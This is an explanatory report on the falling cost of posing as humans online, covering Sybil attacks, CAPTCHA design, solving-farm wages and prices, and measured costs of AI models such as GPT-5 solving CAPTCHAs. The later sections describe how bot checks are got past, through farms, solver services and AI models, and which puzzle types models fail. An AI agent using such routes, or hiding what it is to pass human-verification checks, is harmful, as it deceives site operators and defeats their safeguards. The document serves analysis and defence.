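# The Falling Price of Impersonating a Human Online and Its Economic Consequences

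## What counts as impersonating a human online, and what makes up its price?

Impersonating a human online means getting a website to treat a program, or one of many accounts controlled by one person, as an ordinary individual visitor. Suppose a program registers at an online shop with a name and email address, passes the shop's test for blocking programs, and a week later posts a five-star review of a kettle that its operator never bought. Other shoppers read the review as a customer's opinion, and the shop adds it to the kettle's average rating. The operator has spent something to get the review posted and expects something in return.

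Website owners object to impersonation because many online services are free to join and funded by advertising. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes an arrangement in which each user is an individual who pays indirectly by seeing the advertisements. Someone who opens a thousand email accounts to send spam breaks this arrangement, because there aren't a thousand people behind those accounts to see the advertisements.

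Registering an account, the kettle reviewer's first step, is evidently a common goal for impersonators. For *C-FRAME* (2024), Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues spent 92 days simulating workers at two solving farms, services that send websites' tests to low-paid workers and sell the answers. They recorded 425,257 requests to get past tests on 1,417 sites. About 255,480 of the requests concerned Twitter, and most of those were attempts to create bot accounts. Two farms are a small sample, though, and their customers may have targeted Twitter more than other farms' customers do.

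### Some human, a particular human, many humans

The word "impersonation" covers three acts that call for different defences. Passing as some human means a website accepts a program as a person; the kettle reviewer can have any name. Passing as a particular human means a bank, an employer or a relative accepts an impostor as someone they already know. Identity thieves do this with stolen documents and passwords, and phone fraudsters do it with cloned voices. Passing as many humans means a poll, a shop or a social network counts one operator as many different people.

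A password protects against someone posing as an existing customer, because the site can check the visitor against a record. It doesn't help with new visitors, who have no record. A test that checks whether a visitor is human doesn't stop one person from opening fifty accounts by hand, because that person is human and can legitimately pass each time.

Posing as a particular person also has different economics from inventing one. A thief who does the former gains whatever the victim's money or reputation is worth, and has to collect new details for each victim. Invented strangers have no such limit on supply, and polls, reviews and advertising are affected by the price of strangers and crowds. Some cases mix the two. Google warns of "synthetic identities", which heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* (2026) explains as accounts or profiles that combine real and invented characteristics.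 Such a profile matches no actual person, so it counts as impersonating some human rather than a particular one, even if it includes a real person's details.

Someone who wants to pass as a crowd online usually does it with fake accounts, which look like they belong to independent people but belong to one person who controls many. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (McCoy, Grier and colleagues, 2013) uses a narrower definition, automatically generated credentials that sellers offer by the thousand for scams and malware. But an account set up by hand is just as fake if the same person runs forty others. A program that posts weather warnings under its own name is not impersonating anyone.

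A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence in a system by controlling many identities that the system counts as separate people. It can succeed wherever nothing ties each identity to a different person.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term "Sybil attack" to computer science in 2002, and it was about machines. Douceur distinguished an entity, the machine itself, from an identity, the persistent label by which other machines recognize it. Some networks store copies of a file on several machines so that no single failure destroys it, but if one machine uses all the labels, there is only one copy. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets.

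One of Douceur's lemmas applies fairly well to websites. If a checker tests identities one after another, a single entity can pass as any number of them, because it can reuse the same resources for each test. Websites test applicants one after another, and human attention can be reused in this way. A test at sign-up can therefore make an operator spend time and attention on every account, but it cannot by itself cap the number of accounts. Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who studied identity in online communities, that one can supposedly have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Most defences work by increasing the time and energy each persona takes.

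### The idea behind the CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is an automated test, meant to be easy for people and hard for software, that websites use to keep programs out. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the search engine AltaVista had such a test in 1997, three years before the name existed, which required people to read distorted characters before they could submit a page for indexing.

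A group at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000, and von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined it in *CAPTCHA* in 2003. Their motives included programs that signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute, and the rigging of an online poll. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded voters' network addresses to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon still managed to write a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

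The definition is modeled on cryptography. Because cryptographers cannot prove outright that a cipher is unbreakable, they show that breaking it would require solving a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues used an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence instead. A test qualifies as a CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η could be used to solve the hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that researchers in the field agree a solution is difficult to find. The test's code must be public so that its security never depends on a secret database, and only the random choice of puzzle is hidden from the program. The group called the result a "win-win situation" because either the test keeps programs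 out or somebody solves a useful AI problem by breaking it.

The definition also shows how such a test wears out. Where people do better than programs, a site can widen the gap by asking several times. A program that passes one puzzle in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred tries. People pay for this too, since someone who succeeds nine times in ten passes both only 81% of the time, and so the general method sets many puzzles and accepts anyone who passes more than a certain number. The number of puzzles needed is at most in proportion to

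1 / (β − η)² × ln(1/ε),

where ε is the rate of error that the site will tolerate. Halve the gap between human and machine, and the bound rises fourfold. Once programs do as well as people there is no gap left to widen, and the site has to find a different problem. Von Ahn and colleagues expected as much. They noted that many AI researchers believed all hard AI problems would be solved eventually, and answered that a site could switch to new problems, since a test has to hold only for the moment in which the visitor takes it.

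Their scheme did not account for hired people, who pass a CAPTCHA because it is designed to let humans through. Motoyama and colleagues concluded in 2010 that a CAPTCHA is better understood as an economic obstacle than a technological one. Rijo writes that the premise was economic from the beginning, a task cheap for a human and expensive for software. That fairly describes how CAPTCHAs have worked in practice, but the 2003 paper rests on a claim about what programs could not do and includes little about what passing would cost.

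### From reading letters to scoring visitors

Early CAPTCHAs were nearly all perceptual tests, which rely on seeing or hearing. The first version of reCAPTCHA, a service Google bought in 2009, required every user to read distorted text and type it into a box. In December 2014, Google announced in *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) that AI could read even the most difficult variant with 99.8% accuracy, and that distorted text was no longer dependable on its own. Google replaced it with a tick box. Visitors whom the software still could not confidently classify as human got another puzzle, such as picking out all the photographs of cats.

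The tick box proved very little. A behavioural check ran behind it, which scores a visitor's browser, network address and movements, often without showing a puzzle. By the time Liu (2018) presented the next version in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, about half of users were getting through with a single click. Version 3 dropped the puzzle and gave the website a score. Rijo says that the score ranges from 0.0 to 1.0, with a probable person near the top, and that most sites set their threshold at 0.5. Each site decides how to treat visitors who score below its threshold; Liu suggested a further check, such as verification by phone.

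This approach is now the most common. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement in which 88% of the CAPTCHAs on leading websites were behavioural and fewer than 12% used text. They count products marketed as alternatives to CAPTCHAs as behavioural CAPTCHAs, reasonably, because these products exchange the same kinds of messages with the website. They also count many puzzles, because a puzzle that has the visitor drag a piece into place records hand movements as well as an answer.

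The change affects the price. Once a program acquires the ability that a perceptual test measures, it has that ability for every later visit. A behavioural check measures how closely a visitor resembles the service's previous visitors and produces a probability. The operator can revise the check without telling anyone, so a visitor who passes today may fail next week with the same behaviour.

Google's newest checks use the visitor's phone and body. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026), published in April, described a challenge for suspicious sessions in which the visitor scans a QR code, using a smartphone according to heise online. Zhen says the challenge is meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable", but the announcement gives no figures for what passing it would cost a fraudster. In July, *Google wants you to prove you're human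 with a controversial new reCAPTCHA challenge* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was testing a check in which the visitor makes hand gestures at a webcam.

Fraud Defense also handles AI agents, programs in which an AI model reads pages and decides what to click and type. Heise online gives the example of a verified shopping agent that may look up products freely but faces stricter rules when it tries to pay. An agent impersonates a human only when it or its owner hides what it is, so an agent that declares itself, like this one, is not an impersonator.

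### The parts of the price

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of online crime by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, uses the example of a spammer who wants to sell imitation handbags on Twitter. The spammer needs many fake accounts and buys them from a supplier. That supplier in turn pays for network addresses, people who solve CAPTCHAs, and phone numbers that can receive codes. The spammer and the supplier spend all this money before the first handbag sells. The survey calls the handbag trade a profit center, because it brings in money from outside. It calls the suppliers support centers, which live on fees and would disappear without eventual sales to fund them.

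The operator pays to solve the CAPTCHA puzzle at each attempt, either by hiring a solving farm or by running a program. The account itself usually costs more than filling in a form because of SMS verification, in which the applicant must enter a code the site sends by text message, tying the account to a phone number. Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (2022), manually checked 200 popular websites and found SMS verification on 84 of them, more than any other method. Text CAPTCHAs came next, on 46. The most common combination was SMS verification with a text CAPTCHA, and most sites used no more than two methods. Most of the example sites they name are Chinese, so the mix may differ elsewhere.

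Network addresses add a separate cost. A site can limit how many registrations it accepts from one address, so an operator who wants many accounts needs many addresses. A site can also track phone numbers and addresses across registrations, unlike puzzle answers, so a number already used for one account may be useless for another on the same site.

Conduct is another part of the price. Gao and colleagues note that a fake account sometimes needs continuing activity to escape detection and stay available. The kettle reviewer may need a purchase history, reviews of other products, and text that isn't copied word for word across other accounts. A person or a program has to produce all of this, and the cost grows for as long as the account is in use.

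The last part of the price is loss to detection. If a site closes six out of ten accounts before they earn anything, the operator has to recover the cost of all ten from the other four.

### When an impersonation pays

Let C be the full cost of making and maintaining one fake identity, p the chance that it survives long enough to earn, and V what it then earns. Making it is worthwhile when

p × V > C.

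Dividing by p gives V > C/p. The right-hand side is the break-even value, the amount a surviving identity must earn to cover its own cost and that of the identities lost to detection. Because p already accounts for those losses, C must not include them.

Motoyama and colleagues similarly observed that a CAPTCHA lowers an attacker's expected profit by the cost of solving it. In their account, a scam's profitability depends on that cost, the strength of the site's other defences, and how efficiently the attacker's business makes money. The solving cost is part of C, the other defences affect both C and p, and the efficiency of the business determines V.

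The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A fake identity costs 10 cents for the puzzle, 40 cents for the account and phone number, 20 cents for the network address and $1.30 for conduct, for a total of $2.00. Four in ten identities survive detection, and each survivor earns $6.00. A thousand identities then cost $2,000, the 400 survivors bring in $2,400, and the operator keeps $400. To break even, each survivor must earn $2.00 / 0.4, or $5.00, of which $3.00 covers the identities lost to detection. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these numbers at a time.

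| Invented case | Cost C | Survival p | Break-even value C/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | 0.4 | $5.00 |
| The puzzle becomes free | $1.90 | 0.4 | $4.75 |
| The puzzle becomes free and the site catches more accounts | $1.90 | 0.2 | $9.50 |
| The operator spends nothing on conduct | $0.70 | 0.1 | $7.00 |
| Equally good conduct costs 10 cents | $0.80 | 0.4 | $2.00 |

A free puzzle lowers the break-even value by 5%, because the puzzle made up 5% of the cost. In general, if p stays the same, making one component cheaper can't lower the break-even value by more than that component's share of the cost. But p can change, because a site that notices its puzzle failing can put more effort into finding fake accounts after they register. In the third row, this nearly doubles the break-even value even though the puzzle is free, and the business now loses money at $6.00 per survivor.

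The last two rows show two ways of spending less on conduct. An operator who accepts worse conduct saves $1.30 per identity but ends up worse off, because the site catches nine accounts in ten. If the same quality of conduct becomes cheap, however, the break-even value drops by 60%. With these numbers, a program that can write and behave like a customer would help the operator far more than one that can only read distorted letters.

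The condition simplifies in two ways. It treats survival as all or nothing, whereas a spam account earns a little with every message until the site closes it, so a slow site can lose money to accounts that it eventually catches. It also gives each identity its own value, but in a Sybil attack the value often comes from the identities as a group. Ten extra votes for MIT would have been worth nothing to its students if Carnegie Mellon had led by a thousand. MIT won by 124 votes. In a contest like that, the cost of casting all the extra votes has to be compared with the value of winning multiplied by the chance that enough of them stand. The prize in 1999 was bragging rights, which was evidently enough for a few students who could write a short program.

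## What did it cost to pay people to pass the tests?

Real buyers pay far less than the ten cents per puzzle in the invented example above. The larger solving farms quote prices per thousand solved tests, and since about 2010 they have charged less than $5 per thousand, which is less than half a cent each.

### From $10 to $1

In September 2006, an employee of the security company Symantec described a job advertisement for someone to solve CAPTCHAs for 50 hours a week. This is the earliest case of paid solving that Motoyama and colleagues found. According to Now I Know's *Spam Economics*, 58 people bid between $30 and $1,000. The Symantec employee assumed that a worker would take 30 seconds per puzzle and so solve 6,000 a week. The usual figure for 2006, about one cent per puzzle or $10 per thousand, comes from this estimate.

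This estimate is rough. At 30 seconds per puzzle, the bids ranged from $5 to about $167 per thousand. Workers also turned out to be much faster than that. At 12 seconds per puzzle, the lowest bid, $30, comes to $2 per thousand, so at least one person in 2006 may already have been willing to work for close to the later price.

Job advertisements give a better record of wages. Motoyama and colleagues found offers as high as $10 per thousand in 2007, but a typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010, when some workers earned only 50 cents. Buyers' prices fell too. The Blog Herald's *ZDNet takes a look at the CAPTCHA economy in India* quotes a 2008 report on firms based in Bangladesh that had almost 1,000 workers between them and promised to solve 250,000 puzzles a day at $2 per thousand. *Evil side economy* (Frantzen, 2008) already gave a price of $1 in September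 2008. By 2010 buyers commonly paid $2, and the cheapest farms charged $1.

Anyone who can see and type can do this work, so employers could look for the people who would do it for the lowest pay. They first advertised for workers in Eastern Europe, then turned to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Competition between farms also lowered pay. In December 2009 one farm told its workers that it was losing business to cheaper rivals and would have to cut their rate, which soon fell from $1 to 75 cents.

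Some customers still paid far more. A few farms had deals with the makers of spamming software, who each built one farm's service into their product and shared the revenue. Those farms charged about $7 per thousand tests, and in one case over $20. Independent programmers then wrote add-ons that let customers switch to a cheaper farm, and one of these cut the cost to less than a tenth of what it had been.

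Little of the hiring took place on general job boards. *Dirty Jobs* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues) classified 842,199 projects posted on Freelancer.com between 2004 and 2011 and found that 4,959, or 0.6%, were for CAPTCHA solving. The farms recruited workers and sold answers through their own websites.

### A study from both sides of the counter

For their 2010 paper, Motoyama and colleagues acted as customers and as workers. As customers, they paid eight farms and sent each one a puzzle every five minutes for up to about four months. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. As workers, they joined two job sites, Kolotibablo and PixProfit, which supplied answers to the farms Antigate and DeCaptcher. They never used the answers they bought, and when they received puzzles as workers, they sent them back to the same farm for its regular workers to solve. They also interviewed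 a farm owner, whom they call Mr. E, and his claims agreed with their measurements of his service.

Seven of the eight farms answered 86% to 89% of puzzles correctly, and the eighth about 80%. The researchers had no answer key, so they took the farms' most common answer as the right one. When they checked about a thousand puzzles by hand, they found that answer wrong roughly 8% of the time, so small differences between farms mean little. Accuracy varied more by puzzle than by farm, with a median error rate of 5% on PayPal's puzzles and 57% on those of Youku, a Chinese video site.

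Half of all answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20, which was fast enough for most websites. Paying more brought little extra speed. The most expensive farm, at $20 per thousand, had a median response time of 9.4 seconds. Antigate's was 9.6 seconds at a list price of $1, although the researchers bid $2 to keep their place in the queue.

The researchers also sent bursts of puzzles to measure the farms' capacity. Antigate solved 27 to 41 per second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at once. Two other farms solved about 15 per second, which implies 130 to 200 workers each. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve on the order of a million puzzles a day. At $1 to $2 per thousand, that would bring in only a few thousand dollars a day.

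Mr. E kept half of his revenue as profit. He spent a tenth on servers and bandwidth, and the rest went to workers and to the partners who brought him customers. He had thousands of customers, but between five and ten generated 75% of the traffic. Farms could charge more at busy times. When the researchers paid DeCaptcher $2 per thousand puzzles, it solved 8 per second. A few minutes later they paid $5 per thousand, and it solved 18 per second. The researchers saw no matching rise in workers' pay and concluded that the farm kept the difference.

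### Who did the work, and for how much

Motoyama and colleagues put questions inside the puzzles to learn where the workers lived. One set spelled out digits as words in 21 languages and asked the worker to type the numerals, with Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, as a control. Across six farms, workers solved 39% of the English puzzles and about 35% of the Chinese ones, but only 14% of the Spanish and 6% of the Hindi. Another set asked for the current time. Only a tenth of the 15,775 replies gave a time, but 78% of those matched the time zone of China, which several other Asian countries share.

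The owner of the Captchabot farm told Krebs on Security (2010) that most of his workers lived in Belarus, where Russian is widely spoken. The language test ten months earlier casts doubt on this, because Captchabot's workers solved 69% of the puzzles in simplified Chinese and only 11% of those in Russian. He may have changed his workforce in between, or he may not have wanted to reveal where his workers lived.

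Kolotibablo paid workers between 50 and a little over 75 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, and PixProfit paid $1. Kolotibablo also published the monthly earnings of its top 100 workers, which averaged $106.31 at the start of December 2009 and $47.32 a month later, after the site revised its bonuses. Even the higher figure was roughly what low-paid textile workers in Asia earned. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the paper, called the teams "effectively sweatshop labor" in an NPR interview reported in WBEZ's *Spammers use the human touch to avoid CAPTCHA*.

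The terms protected the buyer. In a notice reproduced by jmason.ie (2008), a site collecting answers to Google's puzzles forbade workers to type random characters and told them an administrator would check their answers before each payment. The site paid only for correct answers, and only once a worker had earned $3.

A 2010 New York Times report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, described Ariful Islam Shaon, a 20-year-old student in Bangladesh who had 30 other students solving the tests for him from their homes. They worked two and a half to three hours a day and made at least $6 every 15 days, or about 13 to 16 cents an hour at the minimum. Eight hours at that rate paid less than the roughly $2 a day that an unskilled male farm worker earned in many parts of India at the time, but the students could do the work at home for pocket money. The report also described an outsourcing company in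 Cochin, India, that put ten employees on the work but gave it up because the revenue, about $200 a month per employee, was too low to justify it. A manager there added that people became less productive as they grew bored.

Pay changed little over the following decade. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that Antigate charged 70 cents to $1 per thousand puzzles and that Kolotibablo paid 35 cents to $1. A worker solving six puzzles a minute for eight hours would make $1 to $2.88 a day. In April 2021 Dan Woods, head of intelligence at the security company F5, signed up with the Russian farm 2Captcha as a customer and a worker. The farm charged 75 cents per thousand for distorted text and paid workers 30 cents. It charged $2.99 for Google's reCAPTCHA and paid $1.01. Woods calculated that a worker would earn $1.20 on text or $2.02 on reCAPTCHA for 11 hours of nonstop work.

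By then the workforce had spread beyond the countries where solvers worked in 2010. Blaze Media's *Why are we forced to fill out CAPTCHAS?* cites the farm Anti-Captcha's own figures, which put about a quarter of workers in Venezuela, followed by Indonesia, Vietnam, India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. The farms said workers made 25 to 80 cents an hour, considerably more than Woods's figures imply. The writer who tried the job solved only five puzzles in about ten minutes, because there was little demand for the basic kind open to new workers. The writer then lost the account after typing an extra "2". Facebook groups for solvers were full of complaints from people who didn't understand why the farms had closed their accounts.

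Kolotibablo's highest earner that week, in Poland, had made $110.45 by solving over 106,000 reCAPTCHAs, or about one every six seconds around the clock. Several people probably shared the account, or a program did some of the solving. Sharing would fit Kolotibablo's advice, which Krebs on Security reported in 2012, that the way to earn real money was to recruit other people to solve under one's account.

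Solving CAPTCHAs for pay can look like any other online piecework to the people who do it. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* lists it as a type of microwork, alongside audio transcription and data cleaning.

### What the buyers wanted

In 2010 a farm's workers usually saw only a picture of the puzzle, so Motoyama and colleagues had to guess from its style which company had made it. Microsoft's puzzles were the most common on both job sites. It was harder to tell why customers wanted the puzzles solved. Captchabot's owner told Krebs on Security that his customers used the service for "legal Webspam, like blog comments", but Krebs also found a $10 program that relied on Captchabot to check lists of credit card numbers.

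Each behavioural check is tied to a particular site, so a farm has to tell its workers' software which web page a request concerns. This reveals which sites the farm's customers are targeting. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues posed as workers using a system called C-FRAME, which recorded the address of each page and then made the request fail, so that the researchers neither solved tests for the farms' customers nor paid the farms. The farms never closed any of the researchers' four worker accounts.

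Three analysts then sorted the targets into 34 uses, leaving out organizations with fewer than five requests. They agreed closely on a sample that they labelled separately, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A selection of the uses shows the range.

| Use | Requests |
|---|---|
| Social media accounts and activity | 276,809 |
| Game accounts | 30,153 |
| Downloads of pirated files | 24,652 |
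| Trial offers and coupons | 11,345 |
| Dating sites | 10,395 |
| Email accounts | 9,533 |
| Copying of government records | 7,064 |
| Delivery shifts at Amazon Flex | 6,739 |
| Event tickets | 1,632 |
| Appointments | 197 |

Social media made up about two-thirds of the requests the analysts examined, mainly because of Twitter. Many of the rest came from people competing for something scarce. On June 22, 2023, when Taylor Swift tickets went on sale, about 90 requests concerned a Brazilian ticket seller. Coldplay's European concerts drew more than 500 in July, and the Rugby World Cup nearly 900 over two months. Buyers also wanted British driving tests, places in a New Zealand visa scheme that took applications for only two hours, and appointments for Spanish visas at sites serving Algeria, Britain, China and Russia. Some apparently filed false claims in class-action settlements just before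 the deadlines.

The number of requests is a poor measure of the money at stake. Resellers can charge desperate applicants for visa appointments, so 197 requests related to visa appointments may have been worth more than several thousand Twitter accounts. The researchers also could not tell how many attempts succeeded, because a site might notice something else suspicious about a visitor who had passed its test. Some uses were fairly ordinary. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* traced one stream of requests to a tool for promoting second-hand clothes on Poshmark, a marketplace that forbids such automation.

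### Why a new kind of test cost the same to pass

Nguyen and colleagues found that farms charged about $1 to $4 per thousand behavioural CAPTCHAs, compared with the roughly $2 per thousand that buyers had commonly paid for distorted text in 2010. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives the same range and calls it stable. Surprisingly, the price had barely moved, even though websites had replaced nearly everything about the tests and companies had spent years designing checks that would be harder for software to pass.

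But a farm sells a person's time. How hard a test is for software makes no difference to its costs unless the test also takes a person longer. If a worker must earn a certain hourly wage to keep going, then

price per thousand = (hourly wage × seconds per test) / (3.6 × worker's share of the price),

where 3.6 converts seconds into hours and single tests into thousands. For 2Captcha's text puzzles in 2021, Woods's figures imply a wage of 11 cents an hour, 10 seconds per test and a worker's share of 40%, which gives a price of about 75 cents. The same calculation can be run backwards to find the hourly wage in other years, assuming that workers never wait for a puzzle or make a mistake.

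| Year and test | Buyer pays per thousand | Worker gets per thousand | Seconds per test | Implied hourly wage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, text | $1.00–$2.00 | $0.50–$1.00 | 10–13 | 14–36 cents | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2012, text | $0.70–$1.00 | $0.35–$1.00 | 10 | 13–36 cents | Krebs on Security |
| 2021, text | $0.75 | $0.30 | 10 | 11 cents | F5 |
| 2021, reCAPTCHA | $2.99 | $1.01 | 20 | 18 cents | F5 |

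The bottom of the range hardly changed in eleven years, before allowing for inflation. Prices had fallen steeply before 2010 because farms kept finding cheaper workers. After that, farms were already recruiting in some of the poorest places with internet access, so there were few cheaper workers left to find. The movement of the workforce from China towards Venezuela and Indonesia is consistent with this, since a farm that wants to keep paying 11 cents an hour has to leave a country once people there can earn more.

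Text puzzles became slightly cheaper, but in 2021 the newer tests cost buyers about four times as much as text puzzles. Workers took twice as long to solve a reCAPTCHA as a text puzzle but earned more than three times as much, so time explains only part of the gap. Fewer people may also have been willing to solve the newer tests. To do so on Kolotibablo, workers had to install software with deep access to their computers, which put off Blaze Media's writer.

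A smaller change of test in 2010 allows a more direct comparison of price and solving time. Microsoft had begun to use a puzzle called Asirra, in which the visitor picks out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. Motoyama and colleagues found that within six weeks DeCaptcher was offering to solve Asirra for $4 per thousand, double its normal price. The median answer took 39 seconds instead of 17, or 2.3 times as long, so the price rose nearly in proportion to the time. The workers don't appear to have received the increase, and they got fewer than half of the puzzles right. A website can therefore make farm labour more expensive by using a test that takes longer to solve. At 18 cents an hour, ten extra seconds add a twentieth of a cent in wages, but every honest visitor has to spend the ten seconds too.

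## Have AI models made passing the tests cheaper?

Software can undercut a solving farm only if it answers puzzles for less than the farm pays its workers, which in 2010 was about 50 cents per thousand.

### A solver that had to succeed 20 million times

Motoyama and colleagues compared a farm owner's options in 2010: software or human workers. In their example, a programmer charges $10,000 to write a solver that gets 30% of one type of puzzle right. At 50 cents per thousand, the same $10,000 would buy 20 million correct answers from workers. To break even, the solver must therefore get 20 million puzzles right, which takes over 65 million attempts.

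The comparison can be written for any method of solving:

cost per success = F / N + r / s

Here F is the one-time cost of building the solver, N is the number of puzzles it solves before it stops working, r is the running cost of one attempt, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The 2010 solver cost almost nothing to run, so only the first term mattered. If it solved a million puzzles before it stopped working, each cost a cent, or $10 per thousand. Hired labour has almost no fixed cost, so only the second term matters, and it came to a twentieth of a cent per puzzle solved.

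Whether solving software was worth its price depended on how long it kept working. Motoyama and colleagues tested reCaptchaOCR, which a programmer had written to show that reCAPTCHA's distorted words could be broken. It solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. A blog post reported the solver on December 15, 2009, and by January 24 reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles. A $10,000 solver that lasted those 40 days would have needed 500,000 successes a day to pay off, about half of what the researchers thought the entire industry could solve. Mr. E, the farm owner, had tried software, found that it stopped working too quickly, and called it "a big waste of time."

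Attackers usually have the easier job in computer security, because they only have to produce a new virus or spam message, while the defender has to recognize it. CAPTCHAs reverse this, because a website can produce a new kind of puzzle fairly cheaply and the attacker has to work out how to read it. Websites could also detect solving software by its low accuracy. Many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failures, and a site could guess from a shift in its overall pass rate that someone was using a solver. Some well-run sites kept a replacement puzzle ready.

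Software did well against weak puzzles that rarely changed. Xrumer, a $540 program for spamming forums, solved nearly all the types it supported within a second and without error. But forums responded by changing their puzzles, and in August 2009 Xrumer's author connected it to two solving farms.

### Paying by the call

A general AI model that accepts images can attempt a puzzle it has never seen, without anyone writing a solver first. This removes most of F, and nobody loses a $10,000 investment when a site changes its puzzles. But the running cost is no longer negligible, because the model's provider charges for every call, including those that return a wrong answer. The cost per success is now roughly r / s.

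Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, measured both parts of that fraction. They gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, counting two settings of GPT-5.1 as separate models. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data, with one price for what the customer sends and another for what the model writes. The cost of a call is therefore

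(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

If a site allows k attempts, the expected number of calls is

(1 − (1 − s)^k) / s.

Wang and colleagues multiply the two to get what they call the expected cost per successful solve. When attempts are limited, though, the product is the expected cost per session, including sessions that fail. If a model solves a puzzle one time in ten and the site allows three attempts, the average session uses 2.71 calls but only 27.1% of sessions succeed, so each success takes ten calls on average. The limit cancels out, and the expected cost per success is again r / s. The product understates this cost only slightly for easy puzzles, but by much more for hard ones.

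With the original instructions, the models solved an average of 42.3% of puzzles on the first attempt. GPT-5, the strongest overall, solved 59.4%. Success varied widely by puzzle type. Models usually did well when they only had to recognize something, such as an animal or a matching picture. GPT-5 took tens of seconds on these easy types, at an expected cost of under 10 cents per success.

Average success rates stayed below 20% on six types: counting dice, placing a dot at the end of a path, picking the largest area, clicking icons in order, selecting the squares that contain an object, and matching a rotation. Each success on these types cost ten to a hundred times as much as on the easy types. Retries explain only part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues found that most of the hard types took two to ten calls per success and the easy ones took one or two. The rest must come from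 longer and more expensive calls. Some hard types have no meaningful price. For example, GPT-5 never solved a rotation puzzle in the main test, so calculating its cost per success would mean dividing by zero.

GPT-5 sometimes explained correctly how to solve a puzzle and still failed it. In a dice puzzle, it said that it should count only the top faces, then added them up to 92 instead of 69. In another, it described the right path but clicked more than 700 pixels from its end. Wang and colleagues then redesigned an easy animal puzzle to require precise positions and counting, and the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero. This supports their view that the weak point was locating things precisely, and suggests that a site could still raise the cost of an automated answer by choosing its puzzles well.

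These results will soon be out of date, since the models all date from 2025 and newer ones probably do better. The sample also works out at only 21 puzzles per type, some of them synthetic, and the models answered stored images rather than using a live website. Even within the study, the list of hard types changed somewhat, because GPT-5 went from zero to 50% on rotation puzzles after seeing two solved examples.

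### Dearer than people

At 10 cents per success, a thousand successes would cost $100, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found farms charging $1 to $4 per thousand for behavioural CAPTCHAs. Ten cents is an upper limit, and some easy CAPTCHA types must have cost less. But to match even the $4 price, a model that passes 60% of the time can cost no more than about a quarter of a cent per call.

Wang and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to the models, that they solve the easy types at a "human-like cost". They compare the models with a human price of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, taken from earlier studies. That is $5 to $20 per thousand, and even $5 is more than the highest price Nguyen and colleagues found. At the prices Nguyen and colleagues found, a model that costs several cents per success is far more expensive than a person.

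Two earlier systems built on general models were also more expensive than farms. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) puts the cost of Halligan, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, at $24 per thousand solutions. It solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 families and typically took 21.8 seconds. Oedipus, which broke reasoning puzzles into smaller steps for GPT-4 or Gemini, cost $30 to $130 per thousand, succeeded 63.5% of the time and took more than 100 seconds. At $4 per thousand, a farm would have cost a sixth as much as Halligan.

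Small models that specialise in one family of puzzles, however, can run on an operator's own computer at almost no cost per puzzle, as Salman and Bicakci's system does. As with the solver of 2010, most of the cost comes up front. Such models are therefore likely to be worth building for a company that sells millions of answers, but much less so for someone who needs a few hundred.

### What solver services charge in 2026

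Many of the businesses that sell answers now use software as well as people, so "solver service" fits them better than "farm". In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) collected the list prices of seven solver services and tested each service on the researchers' own web pages, with 100 trials for every kind of check it supported. Each price range covers several kinds of check.

| Service | List price per thousand | Accepted by reCAPTCHA v3 |
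|---|---|---|
| AZCaptcha | $0.10–$1.00 | 0% |
| CapMonster | $0.60–$1.30 | 0% |
| Capsolver | $1.00–$3.00 | 0% |
| 2Captcha | $1.45–$2.99 | 26% |
| ImageTyperz | $1.80–$2.10 | 41% |
| BestCaptchaSolver | $1.80–$3.00 | 63% |
| Anti-Captcha | $2.00–$5.00 | 30% |

Some of these prices have hardly changed. 2Captcha's highest price is $2.99, the same as it charged for reCAPTCHA in April 2021. Anti-Captcha, also called Antigate, listed solving distorted text at $1 per thousand in 2010 and now charges at least twice that, though for different tests.

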